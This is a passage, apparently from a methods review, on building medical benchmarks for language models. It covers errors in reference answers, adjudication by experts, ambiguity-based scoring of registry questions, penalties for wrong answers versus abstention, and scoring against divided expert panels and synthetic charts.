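| They disagree | 35% | 62% | 38% |
| All cases | 100% | 78% | 70% |

The model's accuracy is 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.38, or about 70%, which is 5 points higher than the 65% measured against the original labels. The abstractors' accuracy is 78%, so the model is 8 points behind them. The original measurement put the gap at 35 points because it assumed the abstractors were always right.

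A correction can also lower a score. If the model had agreed with the abstractors 90% of the time, with the same two error rates, its corrected accuracy would be 82%, because many of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

People who audit a benchmark often reread only the disagreements, which can only raise the model's score. In this example they would add the 13 points where the model was right and the record wrong, but would not subtract the 8 where the model matched a wrong record, and would report 78%. Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026) reread only the disagreements in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*. Three clinicians had used diagnosis lists to score the other illnesses of 200 Swiss orthopedic patients, and had agreed on a consensus score for each. GPT-5 matched the consensus for 149 patients. When the clinicians reviewed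 the other 51, they sided with GPT-5 in 17 cases and with their own consensus in 22, and could not settle 12. Counting the 17 would raise GPT-5's accuracy from 74.5% to 83%, but nobody reread the 149 matches. The reviewers also knew which score was their own, which may have biased them against GPT-5.

The 70% is a rough figure. With 150 cases in each group, sampling error alone gives a range of about 65% to 74%. The figure also depends on one expert's judgement, and another expert might set a different threshold for "depressed mood". The researchers picked the six variables because agreement on them was low, and half the narratives in their samples were "yes" cases, so the error rates don't apply to the whole database.

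The expert also saw only the narratives, while the abstractors had worked from the files behind them. For four of the six variables, the abstractor had answered "yes" and the model "no" in nearly all the disagreements. When the expert sided with the model in these cases, the abstractor may have known something that the narrative left out. The "yes" would then be correct about the death but unfair as a reference answer, because no reader could get it from the narrative.

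This can't explain most of the disagreements, though. Ranjit and colleagues looked at 50 cases in which the model had missed a "yes" on mental health problems or depressed mood. In 88% of them, only one of the two narratives contained the evidence. The model had probably treated the lack of evidence in the other narrative as a "no".

### How clinicians choose between conflicting entries

Someone who sets reference answers from messy records has to decide which entries to believe. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams who were using a language model to extract facts from patients' notes. The clinicians described several rules of thumb for choosing between two values:

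- *Type of note.* One researcher took the date of diagnosis only from pathology or surgery, never from a doctor's ordinary note, because the date there "is not always accurate".
- *Section of the note.* When one pathology report gave two values, another researcher used the one under "diagnostics" and ignored the one under "clinical history", which is background from elsewhere.
- *Date.* The latest note often has everything, unless its author copied an old mistake forward.
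- *Institution.* Some researchers treated a result from their own hospital differently from one that an outside provider had reported.

These rules can give different answers, and the clinicians thought the choice between them depended on the case. Different projects might also adopt different policies. Some apparent conflicts disappear once the question is precise. If a patient's cancer was stage 2 at diagnosis and is now stage 4, both stages are correct, so a question about "the stage" has no single answer until the builder adds a date.

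A fixed ranking of sources is easier to apply consistently. CDC's *Data Elements and Report Options*, a 2008 guide to the violent death data, describes one for race. The system uses the death certificate if it lists a single race. If the certificate is blank or lists several races, the system checks the coroner's report, the FBI's homicide report and the police report, in that order. This left only about 0.6% of victims with race unknown. But a wrong single-race entry on the death certificate stands even if every other document contradicts it.

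For the bleeding man, a rule that put the medication list first would make "apixaban" the correct answer. A clinician would more likely trust the wife's account, which fits the INR better. The technician's note that he had stopped his blood thinner is more recent, but it doesn't name the drug. A builder can write this reasoning beside the answer so that a reviewer can challenge a specific step.

CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the official US rules for coding diagnoses, requires coders in some situations to ask the doctor who treated the patient when they can't tell whether two conditions are related. If the record lacks the detail needed for a specific code, the coder uses one marked "unspecified". Benchmark builders usually can't ask the doctor, though a builder working inside a hospital sometimes could if the case is recent. For an old, de-identified record, the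 equivalent of "unspecified" is often the most accurate answer available.

### Six remedies

| Remedy | Cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second coder | Doubles the coding time | Keeps any mistake both coders make |
| Convene a panel | Several experts' time for every case | Favors the majority, or the most persuasive member |
| Use later outcomes | Waiting, and access to other records | Leaves out patients nobody followed up; can demand hindsight |
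| Accept several answers | Experts have to list them and set limits | Favors vague answers |
| Keep the spread of expert answers | Many experts for every case | Reflects which experts took part |
| Remove the item from scoring | Almost nothing | Makes the scored cases clearer than real ones |

A second coder catches slips but helps less when definitions are unclear. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* reports, citing a review of the methods, that people working alone to extract data from research articles typically make errors in 15% to over 40% of cases, and that a second person reduces the errors without eliminating them. In that project, an audit corrected about a third of the labels for "data sharing", mostly because coders had understood the term differently, so a better manual would have helped more than another coder.

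Two coders can also miss the same thing. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had people check chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors, one short section at a time. In 1,741 sections, several people read the text and all of them thought it contained a claim. They agreed on the verdict for 77% of these sections, but that verdict was "error" in only six cases. GPT-5 then read the answers, and the researchers sent 834 suspicious sections to medical experts. Among these, the experts confirmed 530 of the 592 errors that GPT-5 had flagged and found another 173 that it had missed. When the first readers agreed on "no error", they were probably right most of the time, but they clearly also missed many errors.

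The experts in that study were also fallible. Where two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time. Two professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, agreed 67% of the time. Both groups read comments about the suspected error while reviewing it, which may have made them more likely to confirm it. It is better for an adjudicator to record a verdict before seeing anyone else's, as Ranjit and colleagues' expert did.

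Panels are slow. Ranjit and colleagues had three people separately code narratives for a new variable, whether the person who died had dealt with a lawyer, and then meet to settle their differences. They needed about four weeks and 350 narratives to agree on the definitions, and three months to code the 634 narratives of the final test set. Their agreement by then was high (0.88 on a scale similar to kappa). It takes less work to have two people code everything and have the panel review only their disagreements and a random sample of their agreements.

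Later outcomes can expose mistakes that every reader of the record shares. A pharmacy's dispensing record would show which drug the bleeding man took, just as hospital tests established the causes of death in the verbal autopsy data. But an outcome can also make a reference answer unfair, for example if a scan three weeks later reveals a tumour that nobody could have suspected at the ward round. The builder should use the outcome to check what was true at the time of the decision, and ask experts who don't know the outcome what the right decision was.

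Some disagreements come from how specific the answers are. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked 200 verdicts from an automatic marker of diagnoses and agreed with 96.5% of them. Most of the disagreements involved pairs such as "pneumonia" and "possible lung infection or tumor progression". Either could be good enough for an emergency department, so accepting both is reasonable there. But accepted answers need a minimum level of specificity, or a model could score well by answering "infection" every time.

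Removing an item is right when the builder can't find out the answer and can't tell which answers are defensible. It shouldn't be the first choice, because unclear cases are part of the work. Of the 51 disagreements that Borcard and colleagues reviewed, 12 had no definite answer because the diagnosis list was too incomplete. In a typical example, the list included kidney disease but not its stage, which determines how many points the disease counts for. "The stage is missing" is a correct and useful answer to such a case, so the builder can make that the reference answer instead of deleting the case.

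MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. One of its questions asks for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar is low. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) change the reference answer to "N/A" and suggest telling models that some questions have no answer.

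### Errors in published reference answers

To produce the reference answers for MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 picked out the facts in each note and programs added up the scores. Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals, and accepted a new answer when at least four copies agreed (or three, if another came very close). They found that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different protein in the blood.

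Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. Their results matched the new answers 74% of the time and the originals 20%. Four leading models from February 2026 scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original answers than against the new ones. Some of this gap may overstate the models' accuracy, because the five copies of Gemini could share a misreading that other language models might also make. The 50 disputed cases also can't show how often the undisputed answers are wrong.

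Errors of this size turn up in other benchmarks and in routine hospital data:

| Source | What people checked | Share they found wrong or faulty |
|---|---|---|
| *ClinicalBench* (2026) | Reference answers to questions about MIMIC-IV records | 29.5% wrong, another 19.5% in need of revision |
| *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* | Data that staff had entered from radiotherapy notes | About 7.5% |
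| Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* | Two benchmarks that turn plain questions into database queries | 52.8% and 62.8% |

The ClinicalBench figures come from a single emergency physician. Jin and Zhu's figures include ambiguous questions, which are faults in the input.

### Slips and lasting disagreements

Adjudication works best when there is one right answer and an annotator has missed it. Language researchers long treated all disagreement between annotators as this kind of error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarizes the work that changed this view. In one study it cites, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people's disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as more people answered. If the disagreements had been mistakes, more answers should have moved the group towards a consensus.

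Individual habits explain part of this disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses data in which annotators judged one another's labels. They accepted about 90% of the labels, but some annotators were consistently stricter than others. Abstractors who code death records could differ in a similar way. One might code "depressed mood" whenever a relative mentions sadness, while another might want a clearer sign. The majority answer would then depend on how many strict abstractors happened to read the case.

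Coders' voting habits can also help identify mistaken votes. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, proposes checking whether a model's errors fall on votes that were unusual for the coder who cast them. An unusual vote is more likely to be a mistake, so disagreeing with it counts less against the model. This check requires builders to keep each coder's original answers under an anonymous ID, but many publish only the consensus.

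When experts really disagree, a builder can compare the model's prediction with the distribution of their answers. Suppose 20% of doctors would restart the bleeding man's blood thinner within a week. A model that puts the chance of a doctor doing so at 20% matches the doctors. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains why checking only the predicted amount of disagreement isn't enough. A model that answers 80% predicts the same amount, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2, but puts the majority on the wrong side. The builder also needs to measure how far the model's percentage is from the doctors'.

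Measuring how divided experts are on a question takes a lot of experts. If the true split is 60 to 40, a sample of ten doctors will estimate it to within about 30 percentage points, and getting within 10 points takes more than 90 doctors. For most medical benchmarks, that many is affordable only for a handful of important questions. Three or five opinions are enough to show that a question is disputed, but too few to measure how disputed it is.

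### Do messy cases only add noise?

A sceptic could object that if experts can't agree on the answers to messy cases, then including those cases just makes scores less precise, and a smaller set of clean cases would rank models better. This is partly right, and a little arithmetic shows when. If a share *e* of the yes-or-no reference answers is wrong at random, a model whose true accuracy is *p* will score

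measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If a share *e* of the answers in the key is wrong, the difference between two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, but on average their order stays the same. With 10% of the answers wrong, a true gap of 10 points becomes 8, and the builder needs roughly 50% more cases to detect it. With 22% wrong, the rate in the example from the violent death records, the gap shrinks to under 6 points and the builder needs about three times as many cases. If half the answers are wrong, the scores contain no information.

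Random errors in the reference answers also matter more as models improve. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model is right 70% of the time, about a tenth of the model's answers that are marked wrong are actually right. If the model is right 95% of the time, half of them are.

The objection is strongest when builders keep cases because models fail them. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often the label was wrong in such cases, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Other researchers had already checked the labels by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the images were mislabeled, compared with 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. This "hard" set contained about a fifth of all the mislabeled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. A builder who selects hospital cases because models fail them should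 expect the same effect.

Errors that aren't random can change the ranking, and adding more cases won't fix that. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 questions from one of their database benchmarks and retested 16 systems. One system rose from seventh place to first as its score went from 62% to 81%, and the new ranking correlated at only 0.32 with the old one. The small sample isn't the main reason, because before the corrections the ranking on these 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. However, Jin and Zhu corrected unclear questions as well as wrong answers, so some systems may have gained because the input was easier. Guo found much smaller changes after correcting some of the labels in a benchmark of hard images. The best model's accuracy changed by 1 point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

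A messy chart is still usable if its answer is well supported. If the pharmacy has confirmed the warfarin, the outdated medication list doesn't introduce error into the reference answer. The case can then distinguish models that weigh conflicting evidence from those that copy the first drug they find, which a set of clean cases can't do, however precise its scores are.

A builder can test whether unclear reference answers affect a ranking by scoring every model against each coder's answers separately. This check needs no special method, though *STABLEVAL* (2026) notes that few existing methods aim for rankings that remain stable when annotators vary. If one model leads when scored against the first coder's answers and another leads when scored against the second's, the builder should report a tie.

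## Scoring models by how ambiguous the question is

Some questions about a patient's chart have an answer that any careful reader will find, while others leave trained readers unsure. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds, so it can't show whether a model fails on the clear questions or only on those that people also find hard. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds using two US registries of heart procedures. Participating hospitals have certified abstractors answer hundreds of set questions about each patient, from date of birth to the reason for the procedure.

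### Two hospitals, two registries

The pilot measured documentation ambiguity in the records of three patients with implanted heart devices. For each of 168 questions, a model listed every source in the record that might contain the answer, then judged whether it could answer from each one. Questions about history and risk factors averaged 89 candidate sources, of which the model judged 42% usable. Laboratory questions averaged 25, of which it judged 79% usable. The average for history questions ranged from 25 sources in one patient's record to 157 in another's.

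Abstractors used these results to decide which documents the model should see for each group of questions in the main study. That study took place at a second hospital, with a registry of procedures in which doctors thread a catheter into the heart's arteries. It covered 232 questions and 25 patients, with 4,214 answers in total because some questions don't apply to every patient. Two certified abstractors answered every question independently and settled their differences by discussion. Before seeing the model's answers, they sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved. A second reviewer sorted a random tenth of the questions and chose the same category for 92% of them.

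Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, answered the simpler ones. Newer models have since outperformed both. Each prompt contained the registry's definition of the question and an instruction to answer when confident and decline otherwise.

The abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before any discussion. The models matched the consensus exactly in 87% of cases and partially in 2%, got 9% wrong and declined 1%. Matheson and colleagues put overall accuracy at 89.6%. Their breakdown by category covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each:

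| Category | Example | Questions | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Did the patient get this drug? | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
| Binary clinical presence | Does the patient have diabetes? | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative | Date of birth | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | Haemoglobin | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
| Clinical interpretation | Why did the patient come to the catheter laboratory? | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
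| Event timing | When did the patient arrive? | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

The figures look more like two groups than the steady fall Matheson and colleagues describe, with four categories at 90% or above and two well below. Their test found no significant difference between the bottom two. Scores on the four timing questions were 88%, 80%, 60% and 20%. Without the 20%, for arrival time, the average would be 76%, the same as for clinical interpretation.

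The categories differ in more than ambiguity. Flags need only a yes or no, and many cover complications that few patients have, so "no" is nearly always right. The reason for a visit comes from a coded list, and a time has to match the reference. The models also had to search the entire record for the times of arrival, discharge and the start of the procedure, while for most other questions they got a selection of documents. Matheson and colleagues write that selecting the documents let them study complexity alone, but that doesn't apply to these timing questions.

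Dates and times aren't hard in themselves. In *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026), models extracted 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The best model scored 97.3% on dates, its highest score for any type of field, and 77.3% on fields with a fixed set of categories, though only two of the fields were dates. Each case was a single report, so the model had no conflicting documents to reconcile. This fits Matheson and colleagues' preferred explanation, that a triage note, an ambulance handoff and a billing record can each give a different time.

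### Pooled accuracy and the average question

The 89.6% is a *pooled* accuracy, which counts every answer equally. When Matheson and colleagues counted every question equally, they got 84.0%. If question *i* has *nᵢ* answers, of which *cᵢ* are correct, and there are *Q* questions, then

pooled accuracy = Σ *cᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*

average accuracy per question = (1/*Q*) × Σ (*cᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

Suppose a registry has three questions and 25 patients:

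| Question | Patients it applies to | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Diabetes | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Cause of a rare complication | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Pooled accuracy is 51/55, or 93%. The average accuracy per question is (100 + 96 + 40)/3, or 79%. The rare question is one of the three questions but supplies only an eleventh of the answers, so the model's low accuracy on it barely affects the pooled figure.

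The real registry has the same pattern. The 157 common questions averaged 91.5% and all 232 questions averaged 84.0%, so the other 75 must have averaged about 68%. Those 75 are about a third of the questions but account for only about 360 of the 4,214 answers.

Pooled accuracy is the right way to estimate how many entries in a finished registry would be wrong. A hospital deciding which questions to hand over to a model needs the model's accuracy on each question. But the 75 rarer questions had about five answers each, far too few to judge them individually. A benchmark builder who cares about these questions has to look for more patients to whom they apply.

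### Did the hardest questions have knowable answers?

The models got the reason for the visit wrong for 22 of 25 patients and the arrival time wrong for 20 of 25. Either the chart contained the answer and the models failed to work it out, or the chart allowed more than one answer. Matheson and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They argue that if experts disagreed about these answers, the abstractors should have disagreed nearly as often as the models erred, yet the abstractors agreed 98% of the time. They acknowledge that the many easy questions raise this figure and that they didn't record agreement by category.

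The 98% overall agreement doesn't rule out frequent disagreement on the hardest questions. Two per cent of 4,214 is about 84 disagreements, and the two hardest questions had only 50 answers between them, so the abstractors could have disagreed on all 50 and still have agreed on 98% overall. Some disagreement is likely, because according to the study's notes the frailty scale is "abstractor-dependent" and, for arrival times, "the canonical moment is contested when sources conflict".

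The argument is stronger for the models' errors as a whole. The models gave roughly 380 wrong answers. Even if they were wrong every time the abstractors disagreed, about 300 of those errors would still be on cases where two abstractors had independently given the same answer.

However, the abstractors may have agreed because they shared rules that the models never saw. They all work for one company, Carta Healthcare, and the prompts contained only the registry's definitions. If the abstractors take the arrival time from the triage note and a model takes it from the ambulance handoff, the model will be wrong for nearly every patient, and one more sentence in the prompt could fix it. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, as was done on BRIDGE, would test whether shared rules explain the agreement.

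The sample is also smaller than 4,214 answers suggests, because they all come from 25 charts at one hospital. Answers from the same chart tend to be right or wrong together. If each patient supplies *m* answers and the correlation between them is *ρ*, then *n* answers contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With four timing answers per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 timing answers are worth about 40. For arrival time alone, 5 correct answers out of 25 give a 95% interval of 9% to 39%. This interval allows for chance but not for the possibility that the hospital's software records arrivals in an unusual way, which could affect all 25 patients.

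Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, which conducted the study, and the other two advise the company. Carta employs abstractors, so it has some interest in showing that they outperform models. The paper includes results for all 157 common questions, so readers can check much of the arithmetic, but they can't check the charts or the abstractors' first answers.

A repeat of the study could settle most of this with little extra work. The abstractors already answer every question separately, so the builder only has to keep both answers and publish how often they disagree on each question. The builder could then group questions by how often the abstractors disagreed instead of by how hard the questions seemed beforehand.

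### Credit for declining to answer

The models declined to answer 0.2% of medication and event flags and 4.9% of timing questions. All of the timing refusals were on rarer questions. The models gave an answer all 100 times on the four common timing questions in the table, so the 4.9% rate overstates their caution there.

Eighteen of the 157 common questions had an accuracy below 80%. On these, the models gave 277 right answers and 157 wrong ones, and declined to answer 11 times. They could decline sensibly but seldom did. Six of the 11 refusals were on a single question, about planned bypass surgery, and the models were right in 17 of the 18 cases they answered on that question.

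Ordinary accuracy gives a model no reason to decline, because a wrong answer scores zero and so does a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this teaches models to guess, since developers choose between models by such scores. The usual remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*L* for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect

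*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than the break-even confidence

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*), or equivalently *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

Suppose a model is 70% sure that the bleeding man was taking warfarin. With a penalty of 1, the break-even confidence is 50%, and answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. With a penalty of 3, the break-even confidence is 75%. Answering is then worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline. (The same team's earlier *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

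On the 18 hard registry questions, a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer gives the models 277 − 157 = 120 points out of a possible 445. A penalty of 3 gives them 277 − 471 = −194, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The models did worst on these questions, so this result can't be generalized to the rest. Over all 4,214 answers, they would still average about 0.6 points per answer with a penalty of 3.

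The builder must decide whether to tell the model about the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating it in the prompt, as some exams for people do. They tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions, and all four declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, every model still scored below zero. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers conflict. This reduced errors but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

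Leaving the penalty out of the prompt is closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems this way, with a penalty of 4 that the prompt doesn't mention, to measure how they behave as sold. A low score on such a test may only mean that the model answered as if the penalty were lower. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, given no threshold, tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39%. It makes sense to test both with and without the penalty in the prompt, since a model that guesses by default but declines when the penalty is stated needs only a better prompt.

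Neither version guarantees that a model can judge its own chances of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled form of the same rule, points out that the rule only provides an incentive. A model that is 95% confident but right half the time will keep answering and will rightly keep losing points.

The size of the penalty should depend on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct automatic answer saves an abstractor 3 minutes and a wrong one takes 27 minutes to find and fix, then *L* is 9 and the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

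Case records need one more rule, for questions that the record can't answer. A model that says the name of the bleeding man's antibiotic is missing deserves more than zero:

| Model's response | The record settles the question | The record doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | 1 if right, −*L* if wrong | −*L* |
| Says which fact is missing | −*L* | 1 |
| Declines without a reason | 0 | 0 |

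The penalty in the second row stops a model from earning points by calling every record incomplete. To score with the table, the people who set the reference answers have to decide for each item whether the record contains enough information to settle the question.

### Scoring against a divided panel

An abstention rule doesn't help when the record is clear and experts still disagree. Medical schools use the *script concordance test* for such questions. Each question describes a case and a possible decision, then adds a new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the appropriateness of the decision, from −2 (much less appropriate) to +2 (much more appropriate). Experienced doctors answer the same questions individually, and their answers become the scoring key.

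Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the most common scoring rule. If *nᵢ* members of the panel chose answer *i*, and *n*ₘₐₓ chose the most popular answer, then

credit for answer *i* = *nᵢ* / *n*ₘₐₓ

Other rules give more credit the closer an answer is to the panel's. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* lists several, including 1 − |*i* − *m*|/4, where *i* is the answer being scored and *m* is either the panel's most popular answer or its average answer.

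These rules can give very different results when a panel is split. Suppose 15 doctors judge whether a new finding makes it more or less appropriate to restart the bleeding man's blood thinner this week:

| Answer | Doctors | Credit by share of the panel | Credit by closeness to the most popular answer | Credit by closeness to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| −1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
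| 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| +1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Scoring by closeness to the average works poorly here because it gives the most credit to "no change", which only one doctor chose. Scoring by closeness to the most popular answer gives more credit to −2, which nobody chose, than to the answer six doctors chose. Scoring each answer by the share of the panel that chose it handles the split best, although it gives no credit to −2, which is only one step from the most popular answer.

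All three rules score a single choice, so they can't show whether a model knows that the doctors are divided. For that, the model has to give a probability for each answer. If *eᵢ* is the share of experts who chose answer *i* and *mᵢ* is the model's probability for it, the overlap between the two is

1 − ½ Σ |*mᵢ* − *eᵢ*|

A model that is certain of −1 scores 0.53 against this panel, and one that splits its probability equally between −1 and +1 scores 0.90. If credit depended on the share of the panel that chose each answer, a model that answered −1 would get full marks whether or not it had assigned any probability to +1.

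Fournier and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 doctors, because scores are less reliable with fewer than 10 and only slightly more reliable with more than 20. A panel of this size gives a stable total score over dozens of questions, but not a precise estimate of how doctors split on any one question. In their experience with students, questions with some disagreement are best at separating novices from experts, while questions on which the panel is extremely divided mostly add noise.

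A high score shows only that the model agrees with the panel, as *Pain Management in Older Adults* (2026) notes of its own results with 13 geriatricians. The panel should match the work the model will do, since surgeons and family doctors could produce different answer keys.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and fully qualified doctors. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The comparison with people still makes them much easier to interpret, because the test gives partial credit and experts disagree on the answers, so readers can't tell from 63.6% alone whether a model did well.

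### A human score on the same items

Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, show how low human agreement can be on real emergency cases. Two emergency physicians read each new piece of evidence and rated how it changed the likelihood of several diagnoses, from −2 to +2. They gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled the disagreements, and the researchers compared eight models with the result using a *weighted kappa*, which treats near misses more leniently:

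*κ* = 1 − Σ *wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ* / Σ *wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*, with *wᵢⱼ* = |*i* − *j*| / 4

Here *Oᵢⱼ* is the number of times the physicians' rating was *i* and the model's was *j*, and *Eᵢⱼ* is the number expected by chance. Confusing +2 with +1 counts a quarter as much as confusing +2 with −2. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.69.

Those scores can't be compared with the physicians' 52.6%, which counts only exact matches. A rough comparison is possible using the rankings of possible diagnoses at the end of a case. The physicians' rankings correlated at 0.77 with each other, while the best model's ranking, without help from the physicians' reasoning, correlated at 0.63 with the consensus.

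Even with the same measure, it matters what the people are compared with. A physician who helped to set the reference answer has an advantage when scored against it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by scoring each of three physicians against the other two, with a fourth to decide when those two disagree. If *a*ₖ is the set of answers from person *k*, *r*₋ₖ is a reference made without that person, and there are *K* people, then

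human score = (1/*K*) × Σ agreement(*a*ₖ, *r*₋ₖ)

The fairest way to score a model is to use the same references and replace *a*ₖ with the model's answers. That benchmark instead scored its software against the majority answer of all three physicians, so the two results aren't quite comparable.

With only two coders, each is scored against the other's first answers, so the human score in the cardiac registry study is the 98% agreement. The consensus differs from either abstractor's first answers in only about 2% of cases, so the models' score against those answers would be within a few points of 89.6%. The overall gap between people and models is real, but measuring it for timing or interpretation would require agreement rates by category.

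A single human score can also hide large differences between people. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted the same 30 vignettes into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with the reference ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. Five of the eleven models equalled or beat the clinicians' combined 0.52, but a model scoring 0.52 would still be far behind the best clinician. Several models mistook the lowest risk level for the highest or the reverse, which no clinician did.

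The range of human scores and the kinds of error are therefore worth publishing for each category of question. In the endometriosis study, a research assistant scored 98.4% and the best model 86.0%. The assistant's mistakes were mostly in data entry, such as failing to split a three-part measurement across three fields, which a program can catch. The model's mistakes were concentrated in text and category fields, where a wrong answer can look normal and someone has to reread the report to find it.

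## When written or generated cases make the better test

Anyone who builds a test from real charts has to find out what happened to each patient, which is sometimes impossible. When a case is invented, its writer decides what happened. For example, if the writer says that a bleeding man takes warfarin, "warfarin" is the right answer however confusing the rest of his chart is.

An author can also change one feature at a time. Ten copies of the bleeding man's chart could differ only in the age of the medication list, so any consistent difference in a model's answers would come from that. Writing cases also makes it easier to test rare dangers. If a drug interaction appears in one chart in 1,000, a builder would have to search about 50,000 charts to find 50 examples, but could write those 50 instead. Invented patients have no privacy to protect, so anyone can download the cases, check the answers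 and report mistakes.

Simulations also have an advantage when the model has to gather information, because a simulator can supply a result for any test, while a real chart contains results only for the tests that doctors ordered. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes one of the strongest recent results in diagnosis, from a study of simulated cases published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI reports that its system MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

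### Fixing the answers before writing the chart

Synthetic Hospital, the generated benchmark from Park and colleagues, uses most of these advantages. Because the builders fixed each patient's diagnoses before a language model wrote the story, a program can derive most of the reference answers without reading the finished chart. For the patient with a perforated appendix, a diabetic crisis and respiratory failure, the reference answer is exactly those three diagnoses, weighted by severity. Listing other conditions that the chart mentions doesn't affect a model's score.

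The best of ten models had a severity-weighted F1 score of 0.73 on this task. Seven physicians, who worked on only 13 of the patients, averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.89. The top model was a version of Kimi 2.5, which had also generated the records. That may have given it a small advantage, and its lead over GPT 5.3 was only 0.03.

Models can score higher than 0.73 on these charts. In a second experiment, on 100 patients, GPT 5.3 scored 0.71 when it received the relevant chart and 0.84 when it searched the record itself. Llama 4 Scout, one of the weakest models in the first experiment, rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The search may be easier than in a hospital, though, because every later note in these charts repeats the earlier diagnoses in its problem list.

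Park and colleagues released the full answers for 800 patients as training material and withheld the answers for another 268 for use in automatic scoring, which few hospitals could do with real charts.

### What physicians can judge by looking

Physicians could barely tell these charts from real ones. Ten physicians each read five real and five generated charts, and 53% of their 100 judgements were correct (95% interval 43% to 63%).

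Before the comparison, a program converted the real charts from MIMIC-IV to the format of the generated ones. It put the sections in the same order, spelled out abbreviated laboratory panels and dosing codes, and cut radiology reports to their conclusions. It also removed the doctors' assessments and plans, and dropped the last admissions from charts that were too long. It left the sentences in the notes unchanged. The conversion was reasonable, since the layout alone would have revealed which charts were real, but it also removed some of the mess that makes real charts hard to read.

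The physicians were also judging whether a chart looked real, not checking it for errors. Finding a contradiction usually means comparing two entries that are far apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't explicitly simulate missing information, contradictions or documentation errors. The 53% is decent evidence that the patients are plausible, but almost no evidence about whether their charts contain real kinds of error.

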